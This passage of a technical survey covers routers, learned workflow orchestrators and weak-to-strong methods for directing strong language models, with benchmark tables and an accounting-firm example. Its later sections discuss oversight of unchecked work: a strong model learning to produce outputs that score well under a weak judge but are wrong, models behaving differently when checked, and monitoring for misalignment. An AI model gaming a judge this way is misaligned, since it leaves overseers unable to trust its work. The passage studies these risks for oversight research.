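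In their own experiments, Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on four sets of questions. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. After correcting for having picked the best of several candidates, they could not be sure that any router they checked this way beat the best single model. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest real gain.

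None of this shows how much of the remaining gap a better router could close, because the best possible router's accuracy is usually unknown. A router's failure shows only that this router didn't find a useful signal in the query. But if the oracle barely beats the best single model, the firm has little reason to build a router for accuracy. It might still want one to cut costs.

### Predicting success without solving the problem

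A router has to predict whether a strong model will solve a problem that the router usually can't solve itself. It can often do this at the level of broad subjects, just as someone who knows no law can tell a divorce from a patent dispute and find the right lawyer. Fugu mostly called GPT-5.5 for command-line tasks and Gemini for graduate-level science, and each model led the other workers on tests of those tasks.

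Routing is hardest when only one model gets the query right. Li and colleagues found that routers frequently miss that model. Their figures cover a slightly broader group, the queries that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. Two of the best routers, Avengers and EmbedLLM, picked a correct model for 24.6% and 23.2% of these. Picking at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so both routers did better than chance, but they still picked a wrong model for about three queries in four.

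Lu and colleagues found even less skill in the routers they tested on their nine-model benchmark. On queries that at most three models got right, a nearest-neighbour router picked a correct model 34% of the time, while random choice could have reached up to 33%. These queries made up 14% of the benchmark but accounted for about 65% of the gap to the oracle. The routers' choices followed nearly the same pattern on hard queries as on all the others, and they kept favouring the model with the best overall record.

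That may be a sensible choice for a router with so little information. Suppose the firm has 100 returns with pension income. Model A gets 90 right and model C gets 60. Five of the clients have foreign pensions under an unusual tax treaty, and only C handles those correctly. The router could learn to look for signs of the treaty and send those returns to C. If it finds four of the five, the firm gains four correct returns. But if it also sends C ten ordinary returns by mistake, the firm loses about 3.7 correct returns, because A gets 90 of the 95 ordinary returns right and C only 55. The net gain is about 0.3 of a return. To do much better, the router would have to recognise the treaty cases almost as reliably as a model that can apply the treaty.

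Making the router larger has helped little so far. Li and colleagues replaced an embedding model of 7 billion weights with one of 23 million and saw no significant difference in routing. This makes sense if routers lack information about the strong models' particular weaknesses, because understanding the query better doesn't reveal those.

Lu and colleagues suggest showing the router the beginning of each model's attempt. This makes routing more like a cascade and brings back the problem that the judge has to assess work it couldn't do itself. Shihab and colleagues tested a checker that read the answers of all eight of their models, which meant that every model had to answer every question. The checker reached 89.3% on one set of science questions, compared with 88.7% for the best router that saw only the question, but it didn't help on the other tests.

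### Routers in use

These limits haven't held back the market, because customers often want a lower bill more than a higher score. According to Mills, OpenRouter had 8 million users and offered 400 models by May 2026, and in August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it for more than $8 billion. Many people had already used routing in ChatGPT, where GPT-5 switched between models according to the complexity of the prompt. In *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, an article about companies' rising AI bills, Pan Lingfei (潘凌飞) explains that OpenRouter's automatic option lets customers set their preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. The router picked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap model, about a third of the time, and the much stronger GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time.

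Sellers report large savings. Pan mentions that Palantir moved one customer task from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano and cut its cost by 97%. A saving like that may only show that the customer had been using too large a model, which a person could have found with a single check, without paying for a router.

A fairer test compares a router with a random one that sends the same share of queries to each model. LiteLLM, a company that makes routing software, includes this comparison in its *Auto Routing Benchmark*. Its semantic router, which uses a query's meaning, did significantly better than the random version, but a router that scored complexity by fixed rules did not. Both saved about 58% compared with always using the most expensive model, but the semantic router got 82 of 90 checkable answers right, and the rule-based one got 71. A firm can run the same test on its old returns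 before it pays for a router.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released a router in September 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that weighs the expected quality of an answer against its price. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores each request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. That trade could be worthwhile for sorting emails, but an accounting firm would probably spend more correcting the extra failed tax returns than it saved on the model. Cloudflare also cut the bill for its internal code reviewer by 68%, although its *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) credits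 prompt caching as well as routing.

InfoQ adds that practitioners have questioned how well the router tracks the stakes during a long agent session. In another LiteLLM test, a router solved 16 of 21 command-line tasks, as many as Claude Opus 5 alone, for $14.34 instead of $19.74. The same doubt applies there, because the router's classifier read only the current message. In the accounting firm, that message might be "Yes, file it", which looks like an easy request for a cheap model, although it commits the client to every figure in the return.

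## Scaffolding: writing the workflow in which strong models work

A workflow, or scaffold, is a program that calls strong models, passes text between them and runs ordinary code on their answers. Unlike a router, which can only send a request such as "Yes, file it" to a cheap model or an expensive one, a workflow can have a second model check the tax return first.

People usually write these programs by hand, but a weaker model can write them too. It can design one workflow for a type of task, such as tax returns with medical costs, which the accounting firm then runs for every such client. The firm can test this workflow on old returns before relying on it. The model can also design a new workflow for each query after reading the client's papers. This workflow can adapt to an unusual client, but the firm will be running it untested.

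### One program for each task

W4S, which Nie and colleagues introduced in April 2025, designs one workflow per task. The designer is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming. It writes each workflow as a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. Inside the function it chooses the prompts, the number of answers to request and whether to run any code. The method repeats four steps:

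1. The designer reads a description of the task and the results of earlier workflows, writes an analysis, and writes a new workflow.
2. The software tries the workflow on one question. If it crashes, the designer sees the error message and has up to three attempts to repair it.
3. The strong model runs the workflow on questions with known answers, usually 128 of them.
4. The designer sees the accuracy and some of the failed cases, including the correct answers.

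Accuracy is measured on one part of the question set and the failed cases come from another, so the designer can't raise its score by copying answers it has seen into the program.

In training, a workflow earns a reward of 1 if it is more accurate than all the earlier ones, 0.5 if it beats only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. If successive workflows score 50%, 60%, 55%, 58% and 65%, the last four earn 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. To collect training data, the designer wrote five candidates per round. The researchers carried the best one forward but kept all five as examples.

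They then used reward-weighted regression, which trains the designer to imitate its recorded workflows and gives the successful ones more weight. The usual form of this method maximises the average of

Σₜ exp(rₜ/τ) · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the analysis and workflow that the designer wrote in round t, sₜ is what the designer had read, rₜ is the reward, and π gives the designer's probabilities. With τ = 0.4, the value used in the experiments, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 give weights of about 12.2, 3.5 and 1.

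The paper prints a plus sign where this formula has a multiplication sign, which is probably a misprint. Adding exp(rₜ/τ) would make the rewards irrelevant, because that term doesn't depend on the designer's weights and so doesn't change which weights are best. Training would then be plain imitation of good and bad workflows alike. Nie and colleagues also tried plain imitation on the same data and got clearly different results.

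The table gives scores in percent with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model. The designer had trained on GSM Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, and on the programming test MBPP, but not on the last two tests.

| Method | GSM Hard | MBPP | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 39.5 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 36.7 |
| Combining five answers | 45.0 | 74.2 | 90.3 | 39.4 |
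| ADAS | 52.5 | 74.0 | 90.8 | 39.6 |
| AFlow | 52.0 | 83.9 | 92.1 | 42.0 |
| W4S, untrained designer | 60.6 | 86.0 | 92.7 | 39.8 |
| W4S, plain imitation | 57.2 | 72.4 | 94.3 | 39.6 |
| W4S | 76.6 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 45.9 |

ADAS and AFlow, two methods from 2024, use GPT-4o to design workflows without training it for the task. ADAS writes workflows as code and keeps an archive of earlier attempts, while AFlow builds them from ready-made modules for steps such as revising an answer. The archive seems to help ADAS little. In one test, 30 successive workflows did no better than 30 that it wrote independently.

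It is unclear which model designed the untrained W4S workflows. The description of the experiment suggests GPT-4o, but the discussion of the results reads as if it were the 7-billion-weight model before training. Either way, the loop of writing, testing and revising, without any training, accounts for nearly all of the improvement over a step-by-step prompt on MBPP and 21 of the 37 points on GSM Hard.

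The workflow for GSM Hard asks GPT-4o-mini for five Python programs, runs them and returns the most common result. Python does the arithmetic, so the choice of strong model hardly matters. With the same approach, GPT-4o rose from 55.0% to 77.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 53.8% to 78.2%, both within two points of GPT-4o-mini. A person could have written this workflow, since GSM Hard comes from a 2023 paper about solving such problems by writing programs. But none of the hand-made workflows in the comparison runs code on arithmetic.

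Nie and colleagues also compared the cost of designing a workflow for HumanEval and running it on the test.

| | ADAS | AFlow | W4S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design time (minutes) | 131 | 61 | 33 |
| Designer's API calls | $11.30 | $0.60 | $0 |
| Strong model's calls during design | $9.00 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Strong model's calls during the test | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| Total | $20.90 | $1.30 | $0.90 |

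The total for W4S excludes training, which took about one GPU-hour and $10 to $20 in API calls for each of the five training tasks. A firm with a single task would therefore save nothing by choosing W4S over AFlow. W4S solves about four more of the 131 problems than AFlow does.

These strong models are now old. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't tested reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Newer models often check their work or run code without a workflow that prompts them to, so the same workflows would probably help them less.

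### A new workflow for each question

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights, the Conductor, to write a separate workflow for each question. It writes three lists of equal length: the workers to call, the instruction for each worker, and the earlier answers each worker may see. A workflow can have up to five steps, and the last worker's answer is the final answer.

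In one example, tickets cost $20 each. Susan buys four at a 25% discount and Pam buys five at a 30% discount, and the question is how much more Pam pays. The Conductor wrote this workflow:

| Step | Worker | Instruction | Earlier answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Work out the cost of Susan's tickets | None |
| 2 | Model 2 | Work out the cost of Pam's tickets | None |
| 3 | Model 3 | Find the difference | All |

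The first two workers can't influence each other, so a workflow in the accounting firm could get two independent opinions on a deduction before a third model compares them.

The researchers trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. In each of 200 training steps, it wrote 64 workflows for each of four questions. A workflow earned 1 if it led to the correct answer, 0.5 if it ran but led to a wrong answer, and 0 if the software couldn't read it. As in the training of advisors, each reward counted relative to the others for the same question. The prompt identified the workers by number instead of name, so the Conductor had to learn from the results which worker was good at what.

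It learned to use one or two steps for most general-knowledge questions and three or four for hard programming problems. On those, it often had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 plan the solution and GPT-5 write the code, which worked much better than having GPT-5 do the planning. On another programming test, GPT-5 sometimes ignored strict formatting rules, and adding a much smaller model as the final checker fixed some of these failures.

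Over seven tests, the Conductor averaged 77.27%, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5, the best single worker. Gemini did better than GPT-5 on two of the tests, so using the best worker for each test would have averaged about 75.8%. Simple routing could therefore account for roughly 40% of the Conductor's advantage over GPT-5.

The basic Conductor writes its whole workflow before any worker answers. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can read the final answer and choose to write a second workflow. With limits on how long the workers could reason, this version raised the score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.8% to 40.0%. In the second round, it relied less on GPT-5, which had done unexpectedly badly on the test.

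### Rewards for cost and preference

The Conductor's reward does not include cost. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator with 8 billion weights to also consider price, speed and the user's choice of tools. At each of up to 50 steps, it reads the results so far and then calls a tool, which may be a web search, a code interpreter or another model.

The reward for an attempt is

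R = Σₖ Pₖ · Mₖ if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Each Mₖ measures one feature of the attempt, such as correctness, low cost, low delay or how often it used a certain tool. The method rescales each feature across a batch of attempts so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Pₖ is the weight the user gives that feature.

Suppose the accounting firm would rather search its own files than send clients' details to a web search. It gives correctness a weight of 1, low cost 0.5 and local search 0.4. One attempt is correct and costs 4 cents, in a batch where costs run from 2 to 10 cents, so its cost score is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. It searches the local files twice, in a batch where the number of local searches runs from 0 to 4, so its local-search score is 2/4, or 0.5. If other attempts in the batch fail, its reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.575. A wrong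 answer gets a reward of 0, even if it costs less.

The first row of the table is GPT-5 with only the basic tools. The last four models could all call the same tools and models. Scores are in percent.

| Model in charge | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES (fact-finding) | τ²-Bench (customer service) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ |
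| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ |

GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate, because it sent most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, which explains its fairly good scores and high cost. Training raised its scores by 6 to 8 points and cut the cost by two-thirds.

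The trained orchestrator also followed users' stated preferences better than the other models. It still outperformed the other orchestrators when Su and colleagues replaced the specialist and general models with ones it had never used. They had varied the available tools and their prices during training, and they gave the orchestrator a short description of each model's abilities. A firm that changes suppliers may therefore not need to train a new orchestrator.

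### Workflows for longer jobs

Some systems fall between a router and a full workflow. Trinity, a coordinator from 2025, picks a worker and gives it one of several roles. Sakana AI based Fugu on Trinity but dropped the roles to save time. Fugu-Ultra, the slower of the company's two systems, is based on the Conductor and can use up to five steps.

Sakana AI had to change the Conductor's design for jobs in which workers edit files and run programs. When every worker could see everything done so far, those that acted later followed the first one's approach and added little. In Fugu-Ultra, a worker sees another worker's actions in the current workflow only if the orchestrator allows it. But all workers can see what happened in earlier workflows of the same conversation, so they don't have to find the same files again.

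The table compares Fugu-Ultra with the best of three main workers on each test: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Best worker |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 73.7 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 93.2 | 88.5 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder contests) | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 84.2 |
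| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Fugu-Ultra scores about 1.5 points higher on average than the best worker for each test, which is a demanding comparison because nobody knows the best worker in advance. Its largest gains are in programming, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on tests of long texts. The faster Fugu, which picks one worker at a time, beat Fugu-Ultra on three of the eleven tests, so a longer workflow isn't always better. As with Fugu, differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps.

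Sakana AI also had Fugu-Ultra and the three workers spend about 14 hours each improving the training code for a small language model. Over three runs, Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 bits per byte and the best single model 0.9781, where lower is better. Each system's results varied by more than that difference from run to run, so the experiment doesn't show that Fugu-Ultra was better.

### Where the improvement comes from

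Some of the improvement in these results could come from features of the workflow that would help even without a clever designer. A workflow uses more computation than a single call, combines models with different strengths, and may give them tools they would otherwise lack.

Extra computation doesn't explain the Conductor's results when its workers' reasoning is limited. Nielsen and colleagues capped each worker's answers at 4,096 tokens, set its reasoning to the minimum, and compared several methods on four tests.

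| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one answer | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, five times the token limit | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, revising its answer up to five times | 64.5 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, a hand-made workflow with eight calls | 62.1 |
| MASRouter, which picks from hand-made patterns | 56.9 |
| Conductor, three calls on average | 72.4 |

On general-knowledge questions, the Conductor scored 93.1% at 0.9 cents per question, while a vote among five GPT-5 answers scored 91.3% at 1.4 cents.

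However, its advantage over the best single worker on these four tests shrinks from 8.2 points to 1.1 when every model can reason without a length limit. One reason is that GPT-5 already gets 99% on the mathematics test. The smaller advantage also suggests that much of the workflow's benefit comes from planning and checking that a strong model can do by itself if it can reason for long enough. A firm that already pays for a model's full reasoning should expect the smaller gain.

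Combining different workers matters more than the structure of the workflow. With full reasoning, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6% on the three tests that the Conductor hadn't trained for. The average was 69.8% when GPT-5 filled every role in the Conductor's workflows, and 72.9% when all the workers were available.

The Conductor's written instructions help most in programming. Nielsen and colleagues trained another version that chose the workers and what they could see, but told each worker only to solve the user's question. With limited reasoning, this version scored 58.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 64.3% for the full Conductor. On the other three tests, the two versions differed by less than a point. In some workflows, the Conductor delegates its own job by asking Gemini to divide up the problem and tell the other models what to do.

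Replacing the small model as designer is the most direct test of how much it contributes. Nielsen and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini write the workflows, using the same prompt and the three strongest workers.

| Designer | LiveCodeBench | Average of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Conductor | 83.9 | 72.9 |

Without any training, Gemini came within a point of the Conductor on the three other tests. Nearly all the difference is in LiveCodeBench, where the Conductor had trained on an older version of the test. GPT-5 would have scored 82.9% there by answering the questions itself, but as a designer it gave too much of the work to Claude, which was weak at these problems.

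The Conductor had learned from experience which workers to use. GPT-5 might do as well if it were shown a table of the workers' past scores, and a large model with the Conductor's training might do better still, but the comparison included neither. The results support training an orchestrator and show that a small one can be good enough. A small model is cheaper to train and run, but the results don't show that being small has any other advantage.

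Even an untrained orchestrator can achieve a lot with a good structure. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator creates a new helper for each subtask and chooses its instruction, background information, tools and model. With Gemini 3 Flash and no training, the system averaged 71.6% on three tests of long computer tasks, compared with 49.5% for the best of four existing agent programs using the same model. Fine-tuning the orchestrator on expert examples improved its results on one of the tests.

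A small model may also have learned to orchestrate from a stronger one. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to direct newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 77.0% on 13 tests, about 16% above the best competing workflow system, at roughly a tenth of the cost. But before its reinforcement learning, they had trained it on 61,201 examples of successful work by a stronger orchestrator, so part of its skill came from distillation.

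### How small an orchestrator can be

An orchestrator has to write instructions that other models can use and software can read. In early trials for *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried a model with 4 billion weights, but it couldn't divide problems up validly. They give no figures for this failure. They instead used a model with 8 billion weights, which read scientific questions with images and sent parts of them to 16 commercial models.

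Every step in training required a paid call, so they explored each question as a tree, in which attempts with the same opening shared the cost of those first calls. Comparing the branches also showed which choices had helped. Suppose the orchestrator can ask either of two models to read a chart, and attempts succeed 75% of the time with the first model and 25% with the second. The average is 50%, so choosing the first model gets a training signal of +0.25 and choosing the second gets −0.25. The Conductor's training, by contrast, gives every step in a workflow the same credit.

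| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cost of 240 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.9 | $5.97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, vote among several answers | 53.3 | $14.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, debate | 53.3 | $17.65 |
| SciOrch, average of five runs | 55.2 | not reported |
| SciOrch, the run in the main results | 56.7 | $10.42 |

SciOrch leads Gemini by about five questions on the five-run average, which is the more reliable figure. Before training, the orchestrator scored only 40.0%, although it could have called Gemini for every question. An untrained orchestrator, like an untrained advisor, can make results worse.

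The 4-billion-weight model's failure doesn't mean that all models of that size are too small. Nielsen and colleagues trained a Conductor with 3 billion weights that wrote valid workflows, chose the same workers as the larger version and beat all the other methods on LiveCodeBench. It did worse than the larger version because it wrote worse instructions. For example, when a user asked for a final answer without explanations, the small Conductor passed this demand on to the first worker, so the next worker had no reasoning to check.

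Several differences could explain why one small model failed and a smaller one succeeded. The Conductor's prompt included four example workflows, its questions contained no images, and it wrote one plan instead of reacting to each answer. Fugu avoids the problem because it never writes instructions. A firm with a very small model could start by training it to choose between workers and let a person or a stronger model write the instructions.

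### Individual strength and value in a team

Whoever designs the workflow, someone has to decide which models to include. Picking those with the best individual scores seems sensible, but Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, found in October 2026 that these scores say little about what a model adds to a team. They measured a model's contribution as the drop in the team's score when they removed it:

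contribution of model i = score of the full team − score of the team without i

They tested five groups of models on twelve datasets, using twelve ways of combining models from three families: routing, discussion between models, and training models to work together. In 12 of the 15 pairings of a model group with a family of methods, a model's individual score had no statistically significant relationship with its contribution. In the other three, the correlation was weak, at most 0.29. They found no significant relationship among the large general models that a firm would be most likely to rent.

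Overlap between models can produce this result. Suppose models A and B get the same 80 out of 100 returns right. Model C gets only 40 right, but these include 15 that A and B both miss. If the workflow always picks a correct answer when at least one model gives it, the team gets 95 right. Removing A leaves the total at 95, because B gets the same returns right, while removing C lowers it to 80.

This measure can undervalue strong models that are close substitutes, such as A and B, since losing both would be a disaster. The Shapley value, from game theory, corrects for this by averaging each model's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. It credits A and B with about 36 returns each and C with about 23, so the stronger models rank higher again. For a team of four models, the simpler measure takes five tests and the Shapley value takes up to 16. Feng and colleagues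 therefore used the simpler measure, and they report that the two agreed closely in their experiments. An accounting firm could run the five tests on its old returns before deciding which models to keep paying for.

They also trained a model with 27 billion weights to work better with three larger, frozen models, basing its reward on the team's final answer instead of its own. This raised the team's score by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on how the models worked together, and gave the best result in 21 of 24 settings. Training the same model on its own accuracy sometimes improved its solo performance but made the team worse, much as Liang and colleagues had found with Allspark.

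## What each method assumes about the strong model

Before comparing scores, the accounting firm has to find out which methods it can use. Each method assumes that someone can change something in or around the strong model and see enough of its work. Most also assume that the strong model cooperates, meaning that it tries to do the task well and behaves the same whether or not anyone checks the result.

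| Method | What must be changeable | What must be visible | Does training the weak model need correct answers? | Must the strong model cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Weights | Answers | Usually | Yes, wherever the labels are wrong |
| Judging | Weights, or the choice of answer | Answers, ideally with reasoning | Not always | Less than in the other methods |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities, or weights | Token probabilities | Depends on the skill | Partly |
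| Text | Input | Final answers, sometimes drafts or reasoning | Yes, or a user's scores | Yes |
| Routing | Which model the software calls | Past results | Yes, or people's preferences | Yes |
| Workflows | Prompts, calls and tools | Answers at each step | Yes | Yes, but workers can check one another |

The first row includes the word "usually" because Burns and colleagues made most of their weak supervisors by fine-tuning small models on correct answers. A person who labels data doesn't need this step, though they also had to learn the subject. Cooperation matters because some labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor only has to draw out that knowledge. This depends on the model being honest, which they define as reporting what it believes.

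Using a judge's scores as rewards changes the strong model's weights, but a judge can also pick the best of several answers when only the model's outputs are available. An ordinary language model can judge without special training. Judging requires less cooperation from the strong model because it is meant to catch bad work, and debate even allows for a debater that argues for a falsehood.

Proxy-tuning needs the strong model's token probabilities, while the search over pieces of text needs only a service that can continue a partial answer. Proxy-tuning shifts those probabilities directly, so its pair of small models affects the output even where advice to the strong model would have no effect. The strong model still has to supply the knowledge. Example conversations can train the small models to be polite, but the ones in the mathematics experiments learned from checked answers.

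Asawa and colleagues train an advisor with a reward computed from the strong model's final output, so they need only API access to the strong model. A router gets no information from the strong model when choosing which model to use. It relies on past results, so it assumes that a model will do as well on the next task as it did on similar ones.

### A closed commercial model

In late 2026, customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can change very little about the companies' strongest models except the text they send.

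OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026. In July it also excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. The service was already limited to older models. According to a customer's post in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, it offered supervised fine-tuning only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

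The Claude API doesn't currently offer fine-tuning, according to Anthropic, though customers can ask their contact at the company about it. Amazon's cloud service did offer it for one small model, Claude 3 Haiku (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Without a special agreement, then, the accounting firm can't train these companies' newest models on weak labels or a judge's rewards, or train them to reproduce a small pair's log-ratio.

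Token probabilities are nearly as hard to get. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can't request log-probabilities when a model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first. Customers also can't turn off reasoning in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, so the same limit presumably applies to them. GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning and then provide log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. Those might be enough to steer a one-word choice between "deductible" and "personal", but the firm would give up the reasoning that makes these models good at tax.

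Anthropic lets customers call Claude through OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this arrangement ignores requests for log-probabilities and requests to make particular tokens more or less likely. The search method would need Claude to continue a partial answer, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists as an error on both models.

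OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers the full reasoning of these models, but both provide a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes Claude's summary and that recent Claude models leave it out by default. A customer who asks for the reasoning in the answer may receive a refusal. Both companies return the reasoning in encrypted form so that the model can use it in later requests, but the customer can't read it or add to it.

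This rules out Allspark's shared chain of thought. It also limits a judge, which can read the answer and another model's summary but can't tell whether the summary left out an important step. The developer has an advantage over its customers because it can inspect its own model. OpenAI, for example, monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment.

The firm can still use advice, routing, workflows and a judge that picks among finished answers. Advice has become easier in one respect, because customers can now send GPT-6 a correction while it is still working. Anthropic's built-in advisor tool requires an advisor at least as capable as the model it advises, so a firm with a weaker advisor has to put the advice into the prompt.

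Routers like Fugu, which may change models at every turn of a task, can now lose earlier reasoning when they switch. OpenAI removes this reasoning when a conversation moves to a different model family or a less capable model, partly to prevent distillation. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's reasoning when it takes over a conversation, so Opus 5.5's first turn can be slower and more expensive.

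Providers also retire closed models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, the strong model in several experiments on advisors and workflows, on 11 December 2026. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models. The firm can attach its advisor to GPT-5's replacement and test it on old returns, but a router's records for GPT-5 become useless, so the firm has to run the new model on those returns to collect new records.

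A firm that needs more access can run an open model itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the company's open-weight models, which give users the full reasoning. The firm could then use every method in the table, but on a weaker model than the best closed ones.

### Work that nobody can check

Advice, routing and workflows remain possible on a closed model, but in nearly all the experiments the weak model learned from known answers. This creates a problem for anyone who hopes to use these methods for oversight:

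1. During training, an answer key or a test scores the strong model's work.
2. The training procedure reinforces whatever advice, choice or workflow led to a high score.
3. The weak model therefore never has to tell good work from bad, because the answer key does it.
4. Work that nobody can check has no answer key, so the experiments don't show that a weak model could direct it.

Suppose the firm trains an advisor on 2,000 returns that its accountants have checked. A client then brings in a family trust, spread over three countries, that none of the accountants understand. The advisor may have learned to remind the strong model about insurance payments, but it can't check whether the strong model has treated the trust correctly. If the firm has the small model score such returns and trains the strong model on the scores, it is relying on a weak judge, and the strong model may learn to produce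 returns that score well but are wrong.

The argument is right about what most of these experiments measured. Even after training, W4S, the designer with 7 billion weights, has to test its workflows on questions with known answers for every new task. So although it never trained on science, its good score on graduate-level science is no evidence about work that can't be checked. The argument applies less to weak labels, because the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments learned only from their supervisors, though the supervisors had learned from correct answers.

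An advisor can learn preferences from users' scores, which partly removes the need for an answer key. People can often say what they want without knowing how to produce it, but they have to recognise it when they get it. Most people can tell when a review is too long, but hardly anyone could spot a security flaw in a million lines of code.

A weak model could learn to direct a strong one on work that people can check, then apply the skill to work they can't. Burns and colleagues describe a related problem, easy-to-hard generalization, in which a supervisor labels easy examples reliably and the strong model has to extend what it learns to hard ones. Much of what orchestrators learn seems general, such as getting two independent opinions or running code for arithmetic.

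There is some evidence for this. On three tests the Conductor hadn't trained for, its workflows did better on average than GPT-5 alone. Advisors trained with AdviSD also improved results on four benchmarks they hadn't trained on. In both cases the answer key was used only afterwards, to grade the work, as a test of oversight requires.

However, the new tasks were about as easy to check as the old ones. Habits that raise scores on easily checked tasks could be harmful on tasks that are harder to check. An advisor trained on tax calculations might learn that a single definite figure always scores best, and then push the strong model to give one for the family trust, where the honest answer may be that the law is unclear.

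A better test would be sandwiching, which involves both weak and strong humans. Trainee accountants, helped by the advisor, would direct the strong model on tax returns that are too hard for them, and a specialist in international tax would grade the results at the end. Nobody could use the specialist's grades to train the advisor or improve the method. If the trainees did better than the strong model alone, the firm would have evidence that people can direct work they can't check, though not work that is too hard for the specialist as well.

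### A widening gap

If strong models keep improving while their supervisors stay the same, a method has to work across larger and larger gaps. A stable PGR isn't enough. The points that a student loses by learning from weak labels instead of correct ones are

shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − weak)

With a supervisor that scores 60% and a PGR of 0.5, raising the ceiling from 80% to 100% raises the student's score from 70% to 80% but also widens its shortfall from 10 points to 20. The higher score would satisfy most customers. An overseer may care more about the shortfall, because it measures how much of the model's ability the supervision does not elicit.

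Results with weak labels differ by task. In the 2023 OpenAI experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less of it in chess, while recovery in reward modelling was poor throughout. The chess result is the most worrying for an overseer whose own abilities stay the same. We don't know which of these tasks supervising superhuman models will resemble. Burns and colleagues add that such models may learn in fundamentally different ways from today's models, so current trends may not continue.

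In the comparison of humans and models in debate, debate helped GPT-5.2 but made Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge, much less accurate. These models differ in much more than ability, so the comparison gives only a rough measure of the gap for judges.

Advice sometimes becomes less useful as the strong model improves. The Kalamang translation advisor helped GPT-5 much less than it helped GPT-4o mini, but the tax advisor helped GPT-5.2 at least as much as it helped the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

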